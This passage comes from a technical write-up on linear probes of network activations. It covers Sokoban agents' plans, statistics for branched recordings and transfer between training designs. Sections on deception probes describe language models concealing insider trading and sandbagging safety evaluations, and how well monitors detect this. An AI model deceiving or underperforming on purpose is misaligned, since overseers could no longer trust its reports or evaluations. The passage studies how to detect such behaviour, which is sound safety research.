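| Agent-Shortcut, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent-Shortcut, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box-Shortcut, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box-Shortcut, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

An ordinary level may have no second route, or so many that taking a different one proves little. The designed levels make success easy to recognise. The trained probes did far better than the random ones in most cases, but the random results varied greatly. On Agent-Shortcut levels, their standard deviation across five probes was 33 to 38 percentage points, so some random edits must have worked quite often.

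The 200 levels of each type came from 25 designs, each in eight rotated or reflected versions. If all eight versions of a design behaved alike, the standard error of the 80.6% figure would be √(0.806 × 0.194 / 25), or 7.9 points, compared with 2.8 for 200 independent levels. The paper's standard deviation of 2.4 points measures variation between probes, not between designs.

Bush and colleagues also looked at levels unlike any in training, with extra boxes, walls that appeared partway through, or no agent on the board. In the examples they show, the probes still revealed routes connecting boxes to targets. With no agent, no box ever moves, so the correct label for every square is "never" and a plan would count as an error. The evidence therefore has to come from looking at the routes. Bush and colleagues note that in some of these levels the plan later disappeared for unknown reasons.

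### Harder levels and a different result

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied the same type of network and criticised Bush and colleagues for relying on simple toy levels. The criticism applies to the edits. Taufeeque and colleagues also applied it to the probes' accuracy, but Bush and colleagues measured that on ordinary levels, which were easier than the "hard" set Taufeeque and colleagues used.

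Taufeeque and colleagues recorded the agent on hard levels, leaving out the first five steps of each episode because the plan was still forming. They then edited activations to change the direction in which the agent moved or pushed a box from a given square. Bush and colleagues added a fixed amount of the probe's direction, but Taufeeque and colleagues added only enough to raise the chosen answer's score to a target, and set the other answers' scores to zero. If the target is 30 and the score is already 12, for example, the edit raises the score by 18.

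The table shows the results. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The last column is calculated from the average success rate.

| Probe | F1 | Average success of edits | Best case | Three independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87.0% |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% | 19.8% |

The best-case score counts a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious deadlock. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced this score because the agent seemed to resist edits that would leave a box stuck against a wall. But three independent tries at the average success rates would give about the same best-case scores (1 − (1 − 0.493)³ = 87.0% and 1 − (1 − 0.071)³ = 19.8%), so these scores are little evidence that deadlocks caused the failures.

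The two studies' results differ most for edits to the agent's own moves. These edits succeeded at least 90% of the time on the Agent-Shortcut levels and 7.1% of the time on hard levels. The networks, edits and definitions of success all differed too, so the gap can't be attributed to the levels alone. Still, results from Taufeeque and colleagues' own toy levels suggest that layout matters. Where a single box stood beside a target and the agent had two equally good paths, edits to the agent's moves consistently made it follow the chosen path. In a nearly empty level with many possible paths, those edits had less influence, and edits to the box's direction guided the agent better.

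Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent relies mainly on its plan for the boxes and secondarily on its plan for its own moves. On that account, the success rate was unusually high on the Agent-Shortcut levels because both paths led to the same boxes, so the edit didn't interfere with any plan to push them. The encoding can steer the agent, as it did in the designed levels, but the results on the hard levels show that it seldom does so when the boxes constrain the route.

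### Replacing the agent's own pauses

Taufeeque and colleagues also paired one of the agent's own behaviors with a scripted version. The agent sometimes circled back to the same spot without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. They suspected that it did this to gain time to finish its plan.

They first compared steps in these cycles with steps outside them, matched by position in the episode. The box probe's F1 was 51 at the start of a cycle, compared with 68 elsewhere. It then improved by 0.96 points per step inside cycles and 0.60 outside. This fits the explanation, but the agent chose when to circle, so the levels where it circled may have differed in other ways.

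Whenever the agent was about to begin a cycle, the researchers then made it stand still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves as in its own episode for at least 30 steps. Standing still for six steps at the start of an episode removed about 75% of early cycles. Since waiting could replace walking in most cases, the extra computing time probably mattered more than the movement. The researchers acknowledge that a small share of cycles may be accidental.

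### Deception probes trained on instructions

For a language model, the script can be an instruction. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* trained probes on instructed honesty and deception or on simple role-play. These probes ranked responses well in more realistic cases, where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations.

The researchers set the probe's threshold using ordinary chat responses that were unrelated to deception and came from outside the training script, choosing a value that flagged 1% of them. At that threshold, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. It transferred much better than the WebShop gate, which blocked nearly every purchase.

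The researchers nevertheless consider the performance insufficient as a robust defence. One reason to agree is that deception may be rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, the probe would catch 95 to 99 of them and wrongly flag about 999 honest ones, so only about one alarm in eleven would be correct.

The false alarm rate could also be higher than 1% in situations where the model might deceive, because unrelated chat is an easy comparison. An honest answer about a suspicious trade may look more like a deceptive one than small talk does. Researchers also constructed the test scenarios, although the model wrote the responses. A closer pairing would run the model many times on each scenario and compare its honest responses with its deceptive ones.

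## Analysing branched recordings and reading disagreements

Running a model many times from one scenario, or a robot many times from one saved state, produces recordings that resemble one another. An analyst who treats these recordings as independent can overestimate both a probe's accuracy and how certain that estimate is.

### Keeping related recordings together

Suppose the analyst saves 10 parent states at the door, five with the door locked and five with it open, then runs 100 continuation branches from each and records activations one step later. Suppose also that the network encodes nothing about the lock, but every parent leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, such as the robot's exact position and speed.

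If the analyst randomly assigns 80% of the 1,000 branches to training, the training set will include about 80 branches from every parent. A linear probe with thousands of activations as input can learn the ten parents' traces and match each to the right answer. It then scores close to 100% on the remaining branches, because they come from the same parents as the training branches. If the analyst instead trains on branches from some parents and tests on branches from others, the expected score is 50%.

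With contrast branches, the same mistake can push the score below chance. Each parent has one branch with a "locked" signal and one with an "open" signal. If the first is in the training set and the second is in the test set, a probe that relies on features of the parent will wrongly predict "locked" for the second.

Parents from one episode share most of their history, so they and all their branches belong in the same set. Episodes with the same task or layout also belong in one set, including scripted episodes, because a probe trained on the robot's own walk down a corridor could recognise that corridor in a scripted walk.

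The rule applies to everything the analyst fits, including the scaling of the activations, the choice of layer and any decision threshold. In their steering experiments on WebShop, Luo and colleagues divided the tasks into five groups and used only four of them to fit the readout and the edits and to calibrate.

### What a thousand branches are worth

Treating related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found it in 12% of the papers. He suspected it in another 36%, but those papers did not give enough information for him to be sure.

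The cost depends on how similar the branches of one parent are. Let σ_b² be the variance between parents and σ_w² the variance between branches of the same parent. The correlation within a parent is

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

For n parents with m branches each, the variance of the overall average is σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm). Comparing this with the variance for independent recordings gives the effective sample size,

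n_eff = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

| Parents | Branches of each | Total branches | Worth, if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 667 |

If results from branches of the same parent have a correlation of 0.5, 10 parents provide at most as much information as 10 / 0.5 = 20 independent recordings, so going from 10 branches per parent to 100 adds almost nothing. For a probe that is right 90% of the time, treating 1,000 recordings as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. The correct standard error is 6.7 points if the recordings come from 10 parents and 1.2 points if they come from 500.

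A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for the outcomes of agent runs. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question. The correlation between runs of the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining documents. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports 0.39 for repeated runs pooled over three tasks.

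A probe's errors may be more or less correlated than an agent's successes, so the analyst should estimate ρ from the probe's own results. When continuation branches are recorded at the parent state, all branches from the same parent have identical activations, so ρ is 1 and 1,000 branches from 10 parents provide only as much information as 10 recordings.

Estimating ρ from few branches needs a correction. Mustahsan and colleagues use the variance of the question averages as σ_b², but each average contains some run-to-run noise. With 64 runs the excess is negligible. With two branches per parent and no correlation, the same formula gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.33 instead of 0. The correction is to subtract σ_w²/m from the variance of the parents' averages, where σ_w² is the variance among branches of the same parent and m is the number of branches per parent. In an invented pilot with four branches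 per parent, the averages have a variance of 0.045 and the branches of a parent a variance of 0.060. Then σ_b² = 0.045 − 0.060/4 = 0.030, and ρ = 0.030 / 0.090 = 0.33.

### Intervals that resample whole episodes

A confidence interval can take the correlation into account without an estimate of ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for language-model tests whose questions come in groups. Applied to branches, the calculation is

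SE = √( Σ (sum of deviations within a group)² ) / N,

where each deviation is a branch's score minus the overall average, the outer sum runs over the groups, and N is the number of branches. If the branches in a group err independently, their deviations mostly cancel. If they err together, the deviations add up and the standard error grows.

The adjustment can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34, compared with 0.44 when he ignored the groups. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error was 0.51 with clustering and 0.46 without it.

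The bootstrap is an alternative that also works for statistics without a simple formula, such as AUROC. The analyst draws whole groups at random with replacement until the sample has as many groups as the original data, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores gives the interval.

Neuroscientists, who record many neurons from each animal, differ on whether to also resample within groups. *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex* resamples imaging sites and then the neurons within them. *Functional geometry of auditory cortical resting state networks derived from intracranial electrophysiology* resamples only whole participants and calls this the preferred approach when a study samples groups and makes observations within them. For an average over branches, resampling whole groups is sufficient because each parent's average already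 includes the noise from its branches. Resampling the branches too counts that noise twice, which makes the interval about 8% too wide with two branches per parent and ρ = 0.5.

The group should be the largest unit that the analyst sampled and wants to generalise beyond. If the parents came from 1,000 episodes in 20 buildings and the claim concerns buildings in general, the analyst should resample buildings. With only 10 groups, the bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow. For an average, a *t* interval on the 10 group averages is safer, which extends 2.26 standard errors either side instead of 1.96.

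The analyst must also decide how much weight to give each parent. Luo and colleagues could form up to three pairs from a WebShop page with three candidate products, but only one from a page with two. When fitting their edits, they weighted each pair by one over the number of pairs from its page. When measuring how the edits shifted the agent's preferences, they averaged within each page before averaging across pages. Otherwise, pages with more products would have had more influence on the result.

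### Differences within a parent

The correlation that makes extra branches nearly worthless for an average is useful for a comparison. The difference between two recordings with variance σ² and correlation ρ has a variance of

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

The difference between two recordings from unrelated parents has variance 2σ². For two contrast branches of the same parent with a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the variance is half that, σ², because the subtraction removes the parent's effects that both branches share. Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same questions gives the same result, although his worked example for a correlation of 0.5 mistakenly reports a reduction of one third.

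The parent is still the unit of analysis, so 500 pairs of branches give 500 differences. An analyst can mistakenly subtract each parent's average from its two branches and treat the 1,000 results as separate observations. If a pair's difference is 0.4 above the average difference, its two leftover values are +0.2 and −0.2, so the second adds no information. The usual formula for independent observations then gives half the true variance. *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors* (2019) examines this problem in economics, re-estimating 294 regressions from paired experiments with errors grouped by pair instead of by unit.

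At the first step after a change, before the agent has sampled anything new, two runs of the same branch differ only by rounding. Repeating a pair from the same parent therefore tends to add little unless the repeat uses a different version of the change, such as a panel with different wording.

### Dividing a budget between parents and branches

If every run uses the same resources and adding a parent needs no extra resources, the best way to estimate an average is to use as many parents as possible, with one branch each. Mustahsan and colleagues likewise recommend more runs per test question only after using every available question.

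Reaching a parent state usually does cost something, since the agent has to act its way there and the analyst has to save and check the state. Let a parent cost c_p and a branch c_b, so that a budget C pays for n = C / (c_p + m × c_b) parents. The variance of the average is then

(σ_b² + σ_w²/m) × (c_p + m × c_b) / C.

Increasing m makes the first bracket smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives σ_b² × c_b = σ_w² × c_p / m², and so

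m = √( (c_p / c_b) × (1 − ρ) / ρ ).

With ρ = 0.5, the best number of branches per parent is the square root of the ratio of a parent's resource use to a branch's. Suppose a parent uses nine times the resources of a branch, and the total budget would cover 1,000 branches if none of it went to parents.

| Branches per parent | Parents the budget allows | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
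| 3 | 83 | 125 |
| 10 | 53 | 96 |
| 100 | 9 | 18 |

Three branches per parent is the best choice, but any number from one to ten works reasonably well. A rough estimate of ρ is therefore enough, and the analyst should run at least two branches from some parents to obtain it.

For contrast branches, the rule depends on how much the effect of the change varies between parents. If the variance of the effect between parents is τ², the best number of pairs per parent is √( (c_p / c_b) × σ_w² / τ² ). If the effect were identical for every parent, the analyst could use very few parents with many pairs each, but would have to test many parents to find that out. Continuation branches used to label a state are another exception, because each state needs enough of them to keep label errors low.

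### Training on one design and testing on both

An analyst who has both the agent's own episodes and scripted ones can train a probe on each set and test both probes on both sets. Each probe should have the same number of training episodes, and every test should use held-out layouts.

Zhang, Aflalo and colleagues (2020) used this design in *Preservation of Partially Mixed Selectivity in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, with a paralysed woman who had electrodes implanted in her brain. She imagined or attempted squeezing her left or right hand. In one condition, a cursor moved by itself and she squeezed along with it. In the other, her brain activity moved the cursor. The researchers trained a classifier in each condition to tell the four kinds of squeeze apart, then tested each classifier in both conditions.

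The researchers set out in advance how the classifiers would perform under three possibilities. If the brain represented the squeezes in the same way in both conditions, each classifier would work in both. If the representations were separate but arranged differently in each condition, each classifier would work only in the condition it was trained on. If the representations merged once the patient was in control, no classifier could tell them apart in that condition. Both classifiers performed above chance in the condition they were not trained on, which supported the first possibility, though in a single patient.

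A further pattern can occur with an agent, because its habits tie variables together in its own episodes and a script can separate them.

| Trained on own, tested on own | Trained on own, tested on scripted | Trained on scripted, tested on scripted | Trained on scripted, tested on own | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High | One encoding serves both designs |
| High | Chance | High | High | The variable is encoded, but the probe trained on own episodes read a correlate |
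| High | Chance | High | Chance | The encoding differs between designs, or each probe read a correlate of its own |
| High | Chance | Chance | Not informative | Only a correlate is encoded, or the script disrupted the encoding |

Larger versions are possible with several scripts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained probes in each of 16 combinations of fine-tuning and recording conditions to identify which of five concepts a language model was hiding, then tested each probe in the other 15. The paper treats high accuracy in those other combinations as evidence that the probes do not depend on peculiarities of one set-up.

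Above-chance transfer does not prove that an encoding is the same in both designs. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* (Soto and Narasiwodeyar, 2023) demonstrated this with brain scans of the primary visual cortex, where earlier research had established that the encodings of orientation and position depend on each other. A classifier trained to read position at one orientation still worked at others, which researchers would normally take as evidence that the two encodings are independent.

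Part of the reason is that a scanner adds up the activity of many neurons, so different neurons can respond in two contexts and still produce the same total. Researchers can record a network's activations directly, but averaging them over many tokens could hide a difference in the same way.

Soto and Narasiwodeyar recommend a second test of whether accuracy falls between the training context and the new one. Successful transfer supports a shared or nearly shared encoding if there is no detectable fall, and is inconclusive if there is one. They interpret failed transfer with a fall as evidence that the encoding depends on context, but they trained their classifiers with the context held constant. In an agent's own episodes, where the context may predict the label, the same result can mean that the probe learned to detect the context instead of what the label describes.

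### Two outcomes at the door

Suppose the analyst has 1,000 of the robot's own episodes and 1,000 in which a coin flip determines the side, and gets these invented scores on held-out episodes.

| | Tested on own episodes | Tested on scripted episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on own episodes | 95% | 52% |
| Trained on scripted episodes | 90% | 88% |

The lock is encoded, because the lower probe scores 88% on the scripted episodes, where a probe that read only the arrival side would score about 50%. The lower probe also works in the robot's own episodes, so the script did not create the encoding. The upper probe read the arrival side.

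An analyst who saw only the top row might have concluded that the script destroyed the encoding. An analyst who saw only the left column would have preferred the upper probe, which is five points more accurate but useless if anything disturbs the robot's habit. The conclusion still requires the usual comparison with a baseline on the raw observation, including the gripper's position, which the coin does not control.

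The two directions of transfer could differ simply because one probe had much more training data. *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts* raises this concern about brain recordings sorted by whether people reported seeing a stimulus. The participants' answers determined how many trials fell into each group, so the groups were unequal. An agent's choices likewise determine how many of its episodes fall into each group, so those groups can also be unequal.

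Now suppose the scores are these instead.

| | Tested on own episodes | Tested on scripted episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on own episodes | 95% | 51% |
| Trained on scripted episodes | Not informative | 50% |

The missing score would be misleading, because a probe that found nothing in the scripted episodes may still lean slightly towards one side by accident. Side and lock agree in 95% of the robot's own episodes, so a slight lean could give a score near 95% or near 5%.

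The chance-level scores have two main explanations. The network may encode only the arrival side, or it may normally encode the lock but stop doing so when the coin forces an unusual turn. The 50 natural exceptions can help distinguish these explanations, because in them the robot made an unusual turn without a script forcing it.

The probe trained on all the robot's own episodes won't work here because it relies on the side and gets every exception wrong. The analyst needs a new probe that can't improve its accuracy by using the side. One way to train it is to divide the exceptions into five groups of 10, train on 40 exceptions and 40 habitual states with all four combinations equally common, and test on the remaining 10 exceptions. Repeating this with each group held out in turn tests every exception once.

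If the network encodes only the side, the expected score is 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 points. A score of 84% (42 of 50) would be almost five standard errors above chance. That would mean the network encodes the lock in ordinary episodes, and the script would probably be why it doesn't encode the lock in the others.

A score of 54% would be harder to interpret. It would be consistent with a network that encodes only the side, but 80 training states may be too few to detect a weak encoding of the light, and the robot may have misread the light in many of the exceptions. A sensible next step would be to swap the light in saved histories from ordinary episodes. A response above the noise floor would show that the network still carries some information about the light when the robot is at the door.

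The standard error of 7 points assumes 50 independent episodes. If the exceptions came from 10 layouts, with five from each and a correlation of 0.5 within a layout, they would carry about as much information as 17 independent episodes, and the standard error would be 12 points.

### When the information is there but the probe misses it

Transfer often fails in practice even when the variable remains decodable. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, studied Pi0, a network that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They recorded its activations on familiar tasks and on versions with changes such as a new camera angle, different lighting or a rearranged table. Linear probes predicted the positions of the gripper and the object it was handling.

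The researchers compared probes trained and tested on familiar versions, the same probes tested on altered versions, and new probes trained and tested on altered versions. They split the data by whole episodes. The original probes tested on altered versions did worst in 96.6% of comparisons for the gripper and 92.9% for the object. Training new probes on altered versions recovered much of the loss in most cases. They conclude that the information was still present but no longer lined up with the original probes.

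The study's measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For the object's position, the median after transfer was −1.32 with activations from the part of the network that combines images and language. A value that low could still come from predictions that tracked the object. If they followed every movement perfectly but were all displaced by 1.5 standard deviations, R² would be 1 − 1.5² = −1.25. Reporting the correlation as well would distinguish displaced predictions from meaningless ones. The study also didn't test probes trained on altered versions on familiar ones, so the retrained probes might have relied on correlates found only in the altered versions. It used one model and one training run.

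*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) describes a similar pattern in probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The probes did worse on new kinds of task, especially those with long answers, although probes trained and tested on each kind separately still did well.

Retraining requires labelled examples from the new setting. In an ICML workshop paper, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked whether the original training data could have produced a better probe. They trained probes on role-played deception by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

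They first found the top 100 principal components of the training activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. They then built a small set from these, adding at each step the component that most improved the AUROC on the new setting. They used the new setting's labels only to choose components, and fitted the probe's weights on the role-play data alone. They tested the probe on examples they hadn't used to choose the components.

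| | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, chosen components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new setting, top 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

About 15 components were enough to bring a probe trained on role-play close to one trained on the new setting. The low scores in the top row therefore came mostly from the direction the probe had learned, not from missing information.

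In a simple version with the door, let u again stand for the light's signal and v for the arrival side, each +1 or −1. A probe trained on the robot's own episodes might learn the score u + 3v. The score always has the same sign as v, so the probe reads the arrival side and fails on the scripted episodes. A probe trained on the same data but allowed to use only u reads the lock in both designs.

Finding the right components without labels from the new setting is harder. Choosing the components that varied most did much worse on both tests in the table, and choosing those with the largest weights in the original probe did no better than using all the activations. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model describe each component from the examples at its two extremes and judge whether the contrast would carry over to other situations. Using the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUROC to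 0.881 for insider trading but only to 0.662 for sandbagging.

The middle row of the table is an upper bound, because an analyst in a truly new setting would have no labels for choosing components. The study covers one layer of one model, and the researchers did not edit the activations to check whether the model uses the chosen components. The bottom row, like any result from a retrained probe, shows only that honest and deceptive responses can be told apart in the new setting, possibly through some feature other than deception.

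### What to report

The right-hand column uses the invented figures for the robot.

| Item | Example for the door |
|---|---|
| The claim and the states it covers | A linear probe recovers the light's signal at the last step, with the four combinations of lock and side weighted equally |
| Numbers of tasks, episodes, parents and branches | 1,000 own episodes and 1,000 scripted ones, with one state from each |
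| How states were chosen, and how many each filter removed | Every arrival at the door, with none removed |
| States in each combination, and any importance weights | 475, 25, 25 and 475, with an effective sample size of 190 after weighting |
| What each branch changed and what it left alone | The light in the saved history, with the walk fixed |
| Results for unchanged branches | 95 of 100 within 0.4% of the original activations |
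| What the script prescribed, how unusual it was, and how many episodes left it | The turn only, with 3.0 nats of surprise when it broke the habit, and none left |
| Layer and token or step recorded, and the data used to choose them | The final layer at the last step, chosen on training episodes |
| Sampling settings of the agent and of any continuations | The same settings as in ordinary use |
| The unit kept together in the split and in the intervals | The layout, including its scripted episodes |
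| Correlation within a parent, if there are several branches | 0.33, from a pilot with four branches per parent |
| All four cells of the cross-design table, each with a baseline on the raw observation | 95% and 52%, 90% and 88%, with baselines of 95% on own episodes and 50% on scripted ones |
| Scores on natural exceptions, with their number | 42 of 50 correct, with the training method stated |
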